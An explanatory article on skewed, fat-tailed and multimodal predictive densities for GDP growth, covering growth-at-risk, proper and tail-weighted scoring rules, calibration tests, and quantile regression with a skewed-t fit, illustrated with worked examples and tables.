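# Asymmetric, fat-tailed and multimodal predictive densities in macroeconomics, and their value for forecasting recessions

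## Predictive densities and the recession probabilities read from them

A predictive density is a model's probability distribution for a future value, based only on information available when the forecast is made. In macroeconomics that value is usually gross domestic product (GDP) growth, the unemployment rate or inflation. Most forecasts that reach the public are point forecasts, which give a single number, such as growth of 2 percent next year. A density gives a probability for every range of outcomes, so it can be used to calculate things that a point forecast alone can't provide, such as how likely growth is to fall below zero or how low growth would be in the worst 5 percent of cases.

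Standard models assume that the predictive density is a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. Recessions do not fit that curve well, because the economy grows at a moderate pace most of the time but output occasionally drops fast and far. Economists have therefore built models whose densities lean to one side, have fatter tails or have two peaks. They disagree about how much this helps. Some find that a bell curve does as well if its centre and width can change with the state of the economy. Others doubt that a few decades of data, containing only a handful of recessions, can reveal the shape of the density at all.

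The choice matters in practice because central banks publish densities. Since August 1997 the Bank of England has printed fan charts, which draw bands of probability around a forecast, and the committee that sets US interest rates added measures of uncertainty to its projections in March 2017. Ganics, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2019) explain in *From Fixed-event to Fixed-horizon Density Forecasts* that the British method allows for asymmetry. The American one assumes symmetry and bases the width of the density on forecasters' errors over the previous twenty years.

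### How a linear model produces a density

The usual benchmark is the vector autoregression (VAR), a model that predicts each of several variables from past values of all of them. With one lag it reads

y(t+1) = c + A y(t) + e(t+1)

where y(t) lists the variables in quarter t, c holds constants, A holds the coefficients, and e(t+1) is the shock, the part of next quarter that the past does not explain. Suppose that the shocks follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a fixed covariance matrix S. Then, treating the coefficients as known, next quarter's density is normal with mean c + A y(t) and covariance S. Two quarters ahead, the first shock has passed through A and a fresh one has arrived, so the covariance becomes S + A S A′, where A′ is the transpose of A. Each further quarter adds another term. Sums of normal variables are normal, so the density is a bell curve at every horizon.

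In a linear VAR with normal errors, news can shift only the centre of the predictive density, not its width or shape. In a one-variable example with invented numbers, growth next quarter equals 1.2 plus 0.4 times growth this quarter, plus a normal shock with a standard deviation of 3 points. After a quarter of 2 percent growth, the density for the next quarter is centred at 2 percent, and the probability of negative growth is 25 percent. After a quarter of −4 percent growth, the centre falls to −0.4 percent and the probability rises to 55 percent. The standard deviation is 3 points in both cases.

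Both of those densities are conditional distributions, since each depends on today's information. Pooling growth over all dates gives the unconditional distribution, which in the example is normal with mean 2 and a standard deviation of about 3.3. The unconditional distribution can have a long left tail even if every conditional density is normal. This can happen when the conditional densities have high means and small variances in good times, and low means and large variances in bad times. A skewed histogram of past growth rates is therefore weak evidence that any single predictive density should be skewed.

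Rossi and Sekhposyan (2014), in *Evaluating predictive densities of US output growth and inflation*, ran several tests on normal densities from a large set of standard forecasting models, and most of the models failed at least one. But a simple average of many small models' densities was fairly well calibrated for output growth a year ahead. The failures are also hard to interpret, because a wrong mean or a variance that drifted over the decades can make a model fail these tests as easily as a wrong shape can.

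### Probabilities, growth-at-risk and expected shortfall

The probability of an event such as "growth below zero next year" is the area under the density to the left of zero. Events that involve several quarters at once call for simulation. In *Forecasting Global Recessions in a GVAR Model of Actual and Expected Output*, Garratt, Lee and Shields (2014) use a linear model of the G7 economies. They draw shocks from the estimated covariance matrix, run the model forward, repeat this to produce 10,000 simulated futures, and count the share in which the event occurs. To allow for error in the coefficients as well, a forecaster can simulate artificial histories, re-estimate the model on each, and run every re-estimated version forward.

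The method predates the current interest in tails. *Estimating Event Probabilities from Macroeconometric Models Using Stochastic Simulation* (Fair, 1993) applied it to a model of the US economy with thirty estimated equations and normal errors. If a recession occurs in 150 of 1,000 trials, its estimated probability is 15 percent. Most of the uncertainty came from the shocks. For growth in the first quarter of 1990, the standard error of the forecast was 1.84 points with random shocks alone and 1.94 when the coefficients also varied.

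Two further measures describe the bad end of the density in units of growth. Growth-at-risk is a low quantile, usually the 5 percent one; a quantile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies. Adrian, Grinberg and colleagues (2020), in *The Term Structure of Growth-at-Risk*, define it as the number GaR that satisfies

Pr(growth over the next h quarters ≤ GaR, given today's information) = 5 percent

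so that a growth-at-risk of −2 percent means one chance in twenty of growth at or below −2. The measure marks where the worst 5 percent begins and ignores how far it extends. Expected shortfall, the average outcome within that worst share, fills the gap. In *Vulnerable Growth*, the paper from which much of the recent work descends, Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2016) compute it by averaging all the quantiles below the cutoff:

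ES = (1/π) × the integral of Q(τ) from τ = 0 to τ = π

where Q(τ) is the τ quantile of the predictive density and π is the chosen share, here 0.05. For a normal density both measures reduce to arithmetic. Growth-at-risk is the mean minus 1.645 standard deviations, and expected shortfall is the mean minus 2.063 standard deviations. Anyone who knows the mean and the standard deviation of a normal forecast already knows its tail, so these measures carry information of their own only when the density is not normal.

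### What counts as a recession

The accepted dates of US recessions come from a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation. The committee looks for a decline in economic activity that is deep, spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. It weighs income, employment, spending, sales and industrial production without a fixed formula, and an extreme reading on one criterion can make up for a weak one on another. The 2020 recession lasted only two months, from a peak in February to a trough in April, but the committee counted it because the fall was so steep and broad. The committee is cautious about setting dates, and its announcements since 1980 have come between four and 21 months after the turning point, according to the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*.

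Newspapers prefer a simpler rule, two consecutive quarters of falling real GDP. It often agrees with the committee, but GDP did not fall for two consecutive quarters in the 2001 recession. The GDP figures available during 2008 did not show two consecutive declines either, according to Equitable Growth's *Is the U.S. economy in a recession* (2022); the committee declared a recession on other evidence, and later revisions to GDP supported its decision. In 2022, early estimates showed two consecutive declines, but the NBER dated no recession. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, later revised the second-quarter figure from −0.6 to +0.3 percent in its *2024 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2024), so the data no longer showed two consecutive declines.

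Forecasters often use a plain threshold instead, such as growth below zero over the coming year. This is the only one of these definitions for which a recession probability can be read from a single density for annual growth. The two-quarter rule requires the joint distribution of successive quarters, because output can fall slightly for two quarters and still end the year higher. Researchers cannot simulate the NBER's judgement, so they replace it with a rule. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2019) counted a simulated recession whenever unemployment rose for at least four consecutive quarters and GDP fell in at least two quarters, consecutive or not.

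Small changes in how a recession is defined can change its probability considerably. For the five quarters from the start of 1990, Fair obtained a probability of 39 percent for at least two consecutive quarters of negative growth in gross national product. The same model and data gave 52 percent for any two negative quarters. The historical frequencies differ even more. Among five-quarter spans beginning between 1954 and early 1990, 14 percent contained two consecutive declines and 30 percent contained two declines in any order. A forecast of 30 percent is therefore about twice the historical frequency under the first definition but equal to it under the second. Counting every quarter in which output is below its previous peak raises the frequency further. Garratt and colleagues found that in the decade to early 2013, US output fell in 14 percent of quarters but was below its previous peak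 in 41 percent.

### What the forecaster could have known

A probability also depends on the data used to produce it. An in-sample forecast comes from a model estimated on the whole history, including the quarters being forecast. For an out-of-sample forecast, the researcher estimates the model on data up to some date, forecasts the quarters after it, then moves the date forward and repeats. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone made out-of-sample forecasts for 1993 to 2015, starting with an estimation sample of 1973 to 1992. But they used revised data, so their forecasts relied on figures that nobody had at the time. A real-time forecast uses each figure as it stood on the forecast date.

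Fair's probabilities of 39 and 52 percent for 1990 relied on the actual paths of government spending, exports and other outside variables, which a forecaster would not have known at the time. When the model had to forecast those paths as well, the probabilities fell to 28 and 34 percent, although a recession did follow.

The problem is most severe for the National Financial Conditions Index (NFCI), the central predictor in growth-at-risk research. The Chicago Fed's *National Financial Conditions Index (NFCI)* describes it as a weekly weighted average of 105 measures from money, debt and equity markets and the banking system, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one since 1971. Positive values indicate tighter credit and more financial stress than average. In the first week of June 2026, the index was −0.506, about half a standard deviation looser than average, according to FRED's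 *Chicago Fed National Financial Conditions Index (NFCI)*.

Readings for past weeks change as new data arrive and the Chicago Fed re-estimates the index. The official record of earlier versions begins only in May 2011, so Amburgey and McCracken (2022), in *On the Real-Time Predictive Content of Financial Conditions Indices for Growth*, rebuilt the index as it would have looked each week from 1988. Their real-time value for 2 June 2000 is 0.51, which indicates clearly tight financial conditions. In the 2021 version of the index, the value for the same date is −0.06, which is about average. Some series in the index, such as corporate debt relative to GDP, also use GDP directly, so a revised index can contain information about the growth it is supposed to predict.

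### Two forecasts with the same mean and variance

Take two densities for GDP growth over the next year. Forecast A is a mixture, a weighted average of several densities. It puts a weight of 0.8 on an expansion, a normal density with mean 2.5 percent and standard deviation 1, and a weight of 0.2 on a recession, a normal density with mean −2.5 percent and standard deviation 1.5. Its overall mean is 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × (−2.5) = 1.5. Its variance adds each component's own variance to the squared distance of that component's mean from 1.5:

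0.8 × (1² + 1²) + 0.2 × (1.5² + 4²) = 5.25

which makes the standard deviation about 2.29. Forecast B is a single normal density with the same mean and the same standard deviation.

| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of growth below 0 | 19.5% | 25.6% |
| Probability of growth below −1 | 16.8% | 13.8% |
| Probability of growth below −3 | 7.4% | 2.5% |
| Probability of growth between −1 and 1 | 8.3% | 27.6% |
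| Probability of growth above 5 | 0.5% | 6.3% |
| Growth-at-risk (5 percent) | −3.5 | −2.3 |
| Expected shortfall (5 percent) | −4.4 | −3.2 |

A and B have the same mean and variance, but B gives the higher probability of growth below zero. The ranking reverses at a threshold of about −0.6 percent, and A's probability of growth below −3 percent is about three times B's. Nearly half of B's probability of negative growth lies between −1 and 0 percent, in slumps so mild that the NBER might not count them as recessions. Under A that share is about a seventh, because negative growth most likely comes from the recession component.

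A and B differ most on growth near zero. Such growth is a common result under B, but under A it falls in the gap between the two components, and A's density at exactly zero is about a fifth of B's. B is therefore the better forecast if growth turns out to be zero, while A is better if growth is −4 percent, where its density is more than three times as high as B's. Scoring rules add up such comparisons over many forecasts.

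Forecast A differs from a normal distribution in three ways, each of which can occur without the others. A density is skewed if it is asymmetric around its centre, and Forecast A is negatively skewed, with a longer tail on the left. A density has fat tails if it puts more probability on extreme outcomes than a normal distribution with the same variance. Forecast A does this for collapses but not for booms. A density is multimodal if it has more than one local peak, and Forecast A is bimodal, with peaks near 2.5 percent and −2.5 percent.

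## How a density forecast is scored, overall and in its tails

Forecasts A and B both give some probability to growth of −3, 0 or 2.5 percent, so no single outcome can prove either one wrong. Economists therefore compare forecasts with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a density and an outcome into a number, and average that number over many dates. Several scoring rules are in common use, and they can rank the same two forecasts differently.

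### Four scores

The log score is the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to what then happened:

log score = log f(y)

where f is the predictive density and y is the outcome. Higher is better. If one forecast gave the outcome twice the density that another did, its log score is higher by log 2, or 0.69. Only the density at y itself counts, so probability placed just beside the outcome earns nothing.

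The Brier score applies to a yes-or-no event such as a recession. It is (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to a whole density. Let F(z) be the forecast probability of growth at or below z, and let 1{y ≤ z} equal 1 if the outcome was at or below z and 0 otherwise. Then

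CRPS = the integral over all z of (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})²

For each threshold z, the squared term is the Brier score for the event "growth at or below z". The CRPS is measured in points of growth, and lower is better. If a forecast puts all its probability on one number, its CRPS equals its absolute error, so the score improves as that number gets closer to the outcome.

The quantile score judges one quantile, such as growth-at-risk. If Q is the forecast of the τ quantile,

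QS = (y − Q) × (τ − 1{y ≤ Q})

With τ = 0.05, the quantile score is 0.05 times the distance between growth and Q if growth ends above Q, and 0.95 times that distance if it ends below. Raising Q slightly therefore lowers the score by 0.05 per point if growth ends above Q and raises it by 0.95 per point if growth ends below. These effects balance on average when growth has exactly a 5 percent probability of ending below Q, which makes Q the 5 percent quantile. Twice the integral of the quantile score over all values of τ gives the CRPS.

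### What makes a score proper

A score is proper if forecasters can do no better, on average, than to report the density they believe. When lower scores are better, this means that if outcomes come from a distribution G, no other forecast has a lower expected score than G (*Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015). The score is strictly proper if only G achieves the lowest expected score.

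The Brier score shows how this works. Suppose the true probability of a recession is p and the forecaster reports q. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is lowest at q = p. Replace the squares with absolute differences and the expected score becomes p + q(1 − 2p). For any p below one half, the best report is then q = 0. A forecaster who believed in a 20 percent chance of recession would do best to report no chance at all, and would never warn of anything.

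The log score is proper too. If the true density is g, the expected gain from reporting g instead of f is the integral of g log(g/f). This integral is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative because log x ≤ x − 1.

All four scores are proper, but they rank forecasts A and B differently at individual outcomes. In the table, the Brier score is for the event "growth below zero" and the quantile score is for the 5 percent quantile. Higher is better for the log score, and lower is better for the other three.

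| | Growth −3: A | Growth −3: B | Growth 0: A | Growth 0: B | Growth 2.5: A | Growth 2.5: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | −3.0 | −3.7 | −3.6 | −2.0 | −1.1 | −1.8 |
| CRPS | 3.46 | 3.25 | 1.32 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Brier score | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Quantile score | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

The two-peaked forecast, A, has a better log score than B when the outcome is near either peak and a worse one when it falls between them. The CRPS gives the same ranking for outcomes of 0 and 2.5 percent. At −3 percent, however, B has the better CRPS, because A put four-fifths of its probability around 2.5 percent, more than five points from the outcome, while much of B's probability lay in between. B also has the better Brier score at −3 percent because it gave negative growth the higher probability.

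If growth followed Forecast A, A would have the better expected score on every row, though the margin can be small. A's expected CRPS would be 1.20 and B's 1.26, a difference of about 5 percent, even though the two densities have very different shapes. The CRPS is therefore rather insensitive to a second peak.

### Calibration

Scores rank forecasts against each other, so the best-scoring one may still be poor. To judge a forecast on its own, economists check its calibration, meaning whether events given a probability of 20 percent happen about 20 percent of the time. The standard tool is the probability integral transform (PIT), F(y), which is the forecast's cumulative probability at the outcome y. If growth comes in at the forecast's 10 percent quantile, the PIT is 0.10. When the forecasts are correct, their PITs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For one-step-ahead forecasts, they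 are also independent over time.

A histogram of the PITs can show how the densities are wrong. Too many values near 0 and 1 mean that the densities were too narrow, and too many in the middle mean that they were too wide. Suppose that growth follows Forecast A every year but a forecaster always issues B, which has the correct mean and variance. From lowest to highest, the five equal intervals would hold 18, 6, 23, 39 and 14 percent of the PITs, instead of 20 percent each. The second interval holds so few because it covers weak growth that is likely under B but rarely occurs.

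Rossi and Sekhposyan (2016) turn this check into a formal test in *Alternative Tests for Correct Specification of Conditional Predictive Densities*. For every r between 0 and 1, they compute the gap between the share of PITs at or below r and r itself. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov version of the test uses the largest absolute gap, and the Cramér–von Mises version integrates the squared gaps. On a plot of the cumulative share of PITs against r, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov version rejects the forecasts if the curve leaves a band around the 45-degree line. In the worked example in *Tests for correct specification of conditional predictive densities*, the 5 percent band has a half-width of about 1.34 divided by the square root of the number of forecasts. The test can also be confined to the tails, for instance to r below 0.25. For forecasts several quarters ahead, successive outcomes overlap and the PITs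 become correlated, so the critical values have to be simulated from the data each time.

The test evaluates densities as issued, including their estimation error, so a researcher can apply it without knowing the model that produced them. Rossi and Sekhposyan applied it to densities from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose respondents combine models with judgement, and from a standard macroeconomic model. They found that the densities were generally misspecified.

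The test needs a lot of data to detect a wrong shape. In the example above, where B is issued and A is true, the largest gap between the curve and the 45-degree line would be about 0.175 on average. It takes at least 59 forecasts for the band to be narrower than that. Since A and B are forecasts of growth over a year, 59 non-overlapping forecasts would require 59 years of data.

A density forecast can also pass the test without being informative. A forecaster who ignores current news and issues the long-run distribution of growth every quarter can be perfectly calibrated, yet gives the same recession probability in a boom as in a credit crunch. Some tests barely check the density's shape. Berkowitz's popular test converts the PITs so that they should follow a standard normal distribution, then checks only their mean, variance and correlation over time, so a skewed set of values can pass.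 In their earlier study of many small models, Rossi and Sekhposyan added a test based on skewness and tail thickness, which rejected even the averaged densities for output growth one quarter ahead.

A density forecast may also fail a test because the variance of shocks drifts over time. In *Simple Tests for the Correct Specification of Conditional Predictive Densities*, Ganics and Puig Codina found that forecasts of US industrial production growth were calibrated only when the model included stochastic volatility, which lets that variance change randomly.

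### The forecaster's dilemma

Lerch and colleagues show that judging forecasts only by how they did in recessions favours a forecaster who always predicts disaster, a problem they call the forecaster's dilemma.

Their experiment compares three forecasters. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part, with variance 1/3, and an unpredictable part, with variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part and issues the correct density around it. The unconditional forecaster doesn't know it and issues the long-run distribution every time. The extremist knows the predictable part but shifts the correct density up by 2.5. Over 10,000 outcomes, the average CRPS was 0.46 for the perfect forecaster, 0.57 for the unconditional one and 2.05 for the extremist. On the highest 5 percent of outcomes alone, the extremist scored best, with 0.79 against 0.96 for the perfect forecaster and 1.48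 for the unconditional one.

This happens because extreme outcomes are mostly unpredictable. When the outcome is 2, the predictable part is on average only a third of that, about 0.67, so the perfect forecaster's centre is too low by 1.33 on average and the extremist's is too high by 1.17. The effect disappears if the predictable part is large enough, because the perfect forecaster can then anticipate the extremes. Lerch and colleagues name macroeconomics as a likely example of a field where the predictable part is small.

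They also found the effect in forecasts of quarterly US GDP growth from 1985 to mid-2011. One quarter ahead, a small model whose coefficients and variance could drift had an average CRPS of 0.292, better than the 0.330 of the same kind of model with both held constant. But in the roughly 10 percent of quarters with growth below 0.1 percent, the constant model scored slightly better, 0.654 against 0.659. Four quarters ahead, its advantage in those quarters was larger, 0.870 against 0.970.

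Dropping the good quarters has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying the score by a weight w(y) that is 1 in bad quarters and 0 in the rest. The weighted score is no longer proper, because if the true density is g, the best report is proportional to w(y)g(y). Suppose again that Forecast A is true, and that only years of negative growth count. A forecaster then does best by cutting off the part of A above zero and scaling up the rest, which raises the reported probability of negative growth from 20 percent to 100 percent.

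### Scores that put weight on the tail

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, put the weight in a different place. Their threshold-weighted CRPS attaches it to the thresholds z inside the integral:

twCRPS = the integral over all z of w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})²

The weight no longer depends on the outcome, so every date counts towards the score and false alarms still worsen it. Setting w(z) to 1 for thresholds below zero and 0 above concentrates the score on recessions. According to *Weighted scoring rules*, the manual of the scoringrules software package, this kind of weighted score is equivalent to applying the ordinary CRPS to a transformed forecast and outcome. Here the transformation replaces every growth rate above zero with zero.

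A forecaster who announces growth of −4 percent every year with certainty gets a threshold-weighted score of 1 when growth is −3, better than Forecast A's 2.21. But in every year when growth is zero or higher, this forecaster scores 4 against A's 0.07, so the gain of 1.21 in the slump is smaller than the loss of 3.93 in a single ordinary year. In the three-forecaster experiment, a weight on the top 5 percent of outcomes gave scores of 0.018, 0.019 and 0.575. This puts the extremist back in last place, but the forecaster who knows the predictable part scores almost the same as the one who knows nothing. For GDP growth one quarter ahead, the weighted score put the drifting model back in the lead, by 0.052 to 0.062.

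The weighting can also change whether A or B scores better. When growth turns out to be −3, A has the better threshold-weighted score, 2.21 against B's 2.39, although B has the better ordinary CRPS. The ranking changes because the weighting removes the part of the integral above zero, where A's large expansion peak had worsened its score.

The quantile-weighted CRPS works along the other axis:

qwCRPS = twice the integral over τ from 0 to 1 of v(τ) × QS(τ)

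where QS(τ) is the quantile score at τ and v(τ) is the weight. Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2022), in *Capturing Macroeconomic Tail Risks with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, use nineteen quantiles from 5 to 95 percent with v(τ) = (1 − τ)². This leans to the left without isolating the tail. The median still has more than a quarter of the weight of the 5 percent quantile, which itself receives less than 15 percent of the total.

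A similar adjustment exists for the log score. The censored log score is log f(y) if the outcome y lies in the region of interest, and otherwise the log of the total probability the forecast gave to outcomes outside the region. It therefore takes account of the tail's shape and total probability, but ignores how the forecast spreads probability elsewhere. *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (de Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to other proper scores by treating all outcomes outside the region as a single outcome. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) offers a remedy for point forecasts, for which Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious one, and it also averages over all events.

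Researchers disagree about whether tail weighting helps to identify the better forecast. They usually compare two forecasts with the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average difference in score by its estimated standard error. Lerch and colleagues argue that the ordinary log score is hard to improve on. Neyman and Pearson proved that if one of two densities is the true one, the most powerful test uses the ratio of their likelihoods, and the sum of log score differences is the logarithm of that ratio. In simulations by Lerch and colleagues, weighted scores had no consistent advantage and made the comparison worse when thresholds were very extreme. If no outcome in the sample reaches the tail, the forecast that gives the tail less probability automatically gets the better weighted score.

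*Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) argues that a forecast may be good in the region that matters and poor elsewhere, in which case only a weighted score will reveal its merit. The argument above excludes this case by assuming that a forecast is either right everywhere or wrong. de Punder and colleagues give an example with six balls in a vase: one silver, two orange and three blue. Jim guesses one, four and one, in that order, and Pam guesses two, one and three. Pam's guess is closer to the truth overall, but Jim wins a prize only if he draws silver, and he has that probability exactly right. They also prove a version of the Neyman–Pearson theorem for this setting, in which the censored likelihood ratio gives the most powerful test. Censoring therefore suits a central bank that will act only on the probability and depth of a slump, but it discards information that a bank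 needing the whole density would use.

### A few quarters decide the result

An average score can hide a forecast's strengths. Suppose one model assigns twice as much density as its rival to the outcomes in ten recession quarters, gaining 0.69 in log score each time, but loses 0.05 in each of 130 ordinary quarters. Its average advantage is 0.003, which looks like a tie. A plot of the cumulative score difference over time would show the large gains in recessions and the small losses in other quarters.

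Conversely, a single quarter can outweigh all the others. For a normal density, the log score falls with the square of the distance between the outcome and the mean. US GDP fell at an annualised rate of 37.4 percent in the second quarter of 2020, in the logarithmic measure that Carriero and colleagues use. A normal forecast with mean 2 and standard deviation 3 would have scored −88 in that quarter, and one with standard deviation 4 would have scored −51. If 3 were the correct standard deviation in every other quarter, the narrower forecast would gain an average of 0.07 a quarter over the wider one and would need about 136 years to make up the loss.

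The CRPS and the quantile score grow only in proportion to the distance, so extreme outcomes affect them less, but the effect can still be large. In the same study, the 5 percent quantile score of a quantile regression, a method that estimates the quantile directly from current indicators, averaged 0.168 one quarter ahead over 1985 to 2019. Adding 2020 and 2021 raised the average to 0.503. Those eight quarters accounted for about two-thirds of the total penalty over 37 years, which is why the study reports results with and without them.

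Without the pandemic, the sample again has too few recessions. *Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) shows that the difference between two quantile forecasts' scores can be calculated before the outcome is known, except on dates when the outcome falls below at least one of the quantiles. Only these dates, called exceedances, provide new information about which forecast is better, so the effective sample size is the number of exceedances.

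The 5 percent quantiles of forecasts A and B are −3.5 and −2.3. In any year when growth stays above −2.3, B's quantile score is better by 0.062, because its quantile is closer to the outcome. In a year when growth is −3, A's score is better by 0.67, enough to offset B's advantage from about eleven years above −2.3. Now suppose that A is exactly right. The chance of growth below −2.3 is then 11 percent a year, and if the years are independent, there is a 30 percent chance that growth stays above −2.3 for a whole decade. In such a decade B scores better every year by the same amount, even though it is the wrong forecast. The estimated standard error of the difference is therefore zero, and the Diebold–Mariano test finds B better at any significance level.

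Coelho proves that this bias towards the less cautious forecaster arises generally when exceedances are scarce, and that the usual small-sample corrections do not remove it. The bias also appears in data for seven stock indices. In 250-day windows, 18.4 percent of the significant results favouring the less cautious model contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9 percent of those favouring the more cautious model. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) reports similar results from simulations. With up to two years of daily data, tests at the 1 and 2.5 percent quantiles had little power against models that understated the risk, and sometimes picked the wrong model.

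Macroeconomists have about as few exceedances to work with as a 250-day window provides, which is about six at the 2.5 percent level if the forecasts are calibrated. The 140 quarters from 1985 to 2019 should contain seven at the 5 percent level, and these cluster because the period includes only three recessions. Carriero and colleagues note that the NFCI begins in 1971, which leaves too little earlier data for out-of-sample forecasts of the recessions of the 1970s and early 1980s. In their comparison of one-quarter-ahead forecasts over those 140 quarters, one model's 5 percent quantile score was 13.5 percent worse than another's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

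## Growth-at-risk: skewed densities from quantile regression

Economists also use the quantile score to estimate quantiles, by choosing the coefficients that would have given a forecasting equation the best total score over past data. This is quantile regression, and Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone used it in *Vulnerable Growth*, circulated in 2016 and published in 2019. They started from the observation that, in US data, GDP growth and the NFCI are largely uncorrelated in normal times but strongly negatively related in downturns (see their 2018 post on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics). An ordinary regression line averages over both situations.

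### A separate regression for each quantile

The method treats each quantile of future growth as a straight-line function of current conditions:

Q(τ) = a(τ) + b(τ) × current growth + c(τ) × NFCI

Future growth, y, is the average annualised rate over the next quarter or the next four quarters. For each τ, the coefficients minimise the total quantile score, so with τ = 0.05 about 5 percent of past outcomes fall below the fitted line. Ordinary least squares minimises squared errors instead, so it estimates the mean.

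Each quantile has its own coefficients. In a linear VAR with normal errors, b and c would be the same at every quantile, because news shifts the density without changing its shape. If c is more negative at the 5 percent quantile than at the 95 percent quantile, tighter financial conditions lower the bottom of the density more than the top, so the density widens as it shifts down.

Straight lines with different slopes must cross somewhere. Beyond the crossing, the estimated 5 percent quantile would lie above the 25 percent quantile, which is impossible. Even where the lines do not cross, a few quantiles do not determine the whole density, so the method needs a second step.

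### Fitting the skewed-t

In that step Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone fit a skewed-t distribution, a single-peaked density with four parameters. With z = (y − μ)/σ, it is

f(y) = (2/σ) × t(z; ν) × T(αz√((ν + 1)/(ν + z²)); ν + 1)

where t and T are the density and the cumulative distribution of Student's t, a symmetric bell curve with fatter tails than the normal. The number after each semicolon is its degrees of freedom.

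The location μ moves the density left or right, and the scale σ stretches it. The degrees of freedom ν set the thickness of the tails, which are fat when ν is small and approach those of a normal density as ν grows. The shape parameter α skews the density by multiplying the symmetric curve by 2T, which equals 1 at μ. If α is zero, the density stays symmetric. If α is negative, 2T is above 1 to the left of μ and below 1 to the right, so probability moves to the left. With α = −2 and a very large ν, 2T nearly doubles the density one σ below μ and cuts it by about 95 percent one σ above.

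Changing α also changes the mean and the variance, so the parameters have to be interpreted together. In the example with α = −2, the mean is 0.71σ below μ and the standard deviation is 0.70σ.

For each quarter, Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone choose the four parameters of the skewed-t to minimize the sum of squared distances between its 5, 25, 75 and 95 percent quantiles and the regression estimates. Four parameters can usually match four quantiles almost exactly, so a close fit doesn't show that the skewed-t is the right shape. The skewed-t also can't have a second peak, although other researchers build densities from the same quantiles without that restriction.

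Below the 5 percent quantile, the density is an extrapolation. Growth-at-risk comes almost directly from the regression, but expected shortfall averages the extrapolated quantiles, so it depends heavily on ν. In a symmetric density, expected shortfall is 25 percent further from the centre than growth-at-risk if the tails are normal, and 65 percent further if ν is 3.

Bellocca, Garrón and colleagues (2025), in *FARS*, present an R package that implements the procedure and can replace the NFCI with common factors from a large set of economic series. They also point to an Excel toolkit for the procedure from the International Monetary Fund.

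### The lower tail moves and the upper tail hardly does

*Vulnerable Growth* uses US data from 1973 to 2015. The coefficients on the NFCI differ greatly across quantiles, while those on current growth do not. To test whether chance could explain the differences, Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone simulated 1,000 histories from a linear VAR with normal shocks and calculated the slopes in each. The actual NFCI slopes at low and high quantiles differed significantly from the ordinary regression slope at the 10 percent level. Current growth helped to forecast the median but added little about the tails.

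In *Robust Econometrics for Growth-at-Risk*, Adrian, Sasaki and Wang (2025) fitted a skewed-t distribution to the same data in a single step, with all four parameters depending on current growth and the NFCI. To show the size of the effect, their coefficients can be used to calculate the following quantiles for growth over the next year when current growth is at its average of about 2.8 percent.

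| | NFCI at 0 (average) | NFCI at 2 (tight) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent quantile | 0.4 | −5.2 |
| Median | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 95 percent quantile | 7.8 | 7.6 |

Tighter financial conditions lower the 5 percent quantile by more than five points and the median by about two, but hardly change the 95 percent quantile. When the NFCI is 0, the 95 percent quantile is further from the median than the 5 percent quantile is. Both are 6.4 points away when the NFCI is 2, so the density loses its positive skew but does not become negatively skewed. Downside risk grows because the median falls while the density widens, and these two movements nearly cancel out in the upper tail.

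Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone similarly report that location and scale account for most of the movement in their densities, while α and ν are relatively stable. For the fourth quarter of 2008, their density is more negatively skewed than one based on current growth alone. But they also found that a normal density whose mean and variance depend on the same predictors reproduces the main pattern. The abstract of their 2016 draft included the phrase "a highly skewed distribution", which the published abstract omits.

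In their out-of-sample test, the quantiles were almost identical to those from the full sample, even though the forecasts for the 2007–09 crisis used data that did not include it. The PITs stayed inside the confidence band at the lower quantiles but fell outside it in the centre of the distribution, so the densities were better calibrated for bad outcomes than for ordinary ones. Later researchers doubt how much of this predictive power remains in real-time forecasting.

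To explain why financial conditions predict the lower tail, Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone favour amplification, in which a shock weakens banks and other lenders, they cut credit, and the downturn deepens. But Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone accept that the NFCI may simply reflect bad news before GDP does.

### Loose conditions now, more risk later

Adrian, Grinberg and colleagues examine this point in *The Term Structure of Growth-at-Risk*, which covers 11 advanced economies and horizons from one to twelve quarters. For most countries the data begin between the mid-1970s and the early 1980s. The predictors are current growth, inflation, credit growth and an index of financial conditions for each country, built from up to 17 market indicators. They run a separate regression for each horizon, so the estimated effect of financial conditions can differ freely across horizons.

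The asymmetry in US data also appears across these countries. Four quarters ahead, growth-at-risk averaged −1.2 percent with a standard deviation of 1.23 points, while the 95 percent quantile averaged 5.25 percent with a standard deviation of 0.36 points.

Loose financial conditions raise growth-at-risk over the first few quarters and lower it later. The reversal is sharper during a credit boom, which the study defines as when financial conditions are among the loosest 30 percent and growth in credit relative to GDP is among the fastest 30 percent. Starting from the loosest 1 percent of conditions in a credit boom, growth-at-risk is about 1 percent in the near term but falls below −2 percent at around eight quarters. Starting from average conditions, it rises at first and then levels out at about −0.5 percent. Median growth also falls, though much less, so higher expected growth later does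 not compensate for the extra risk.

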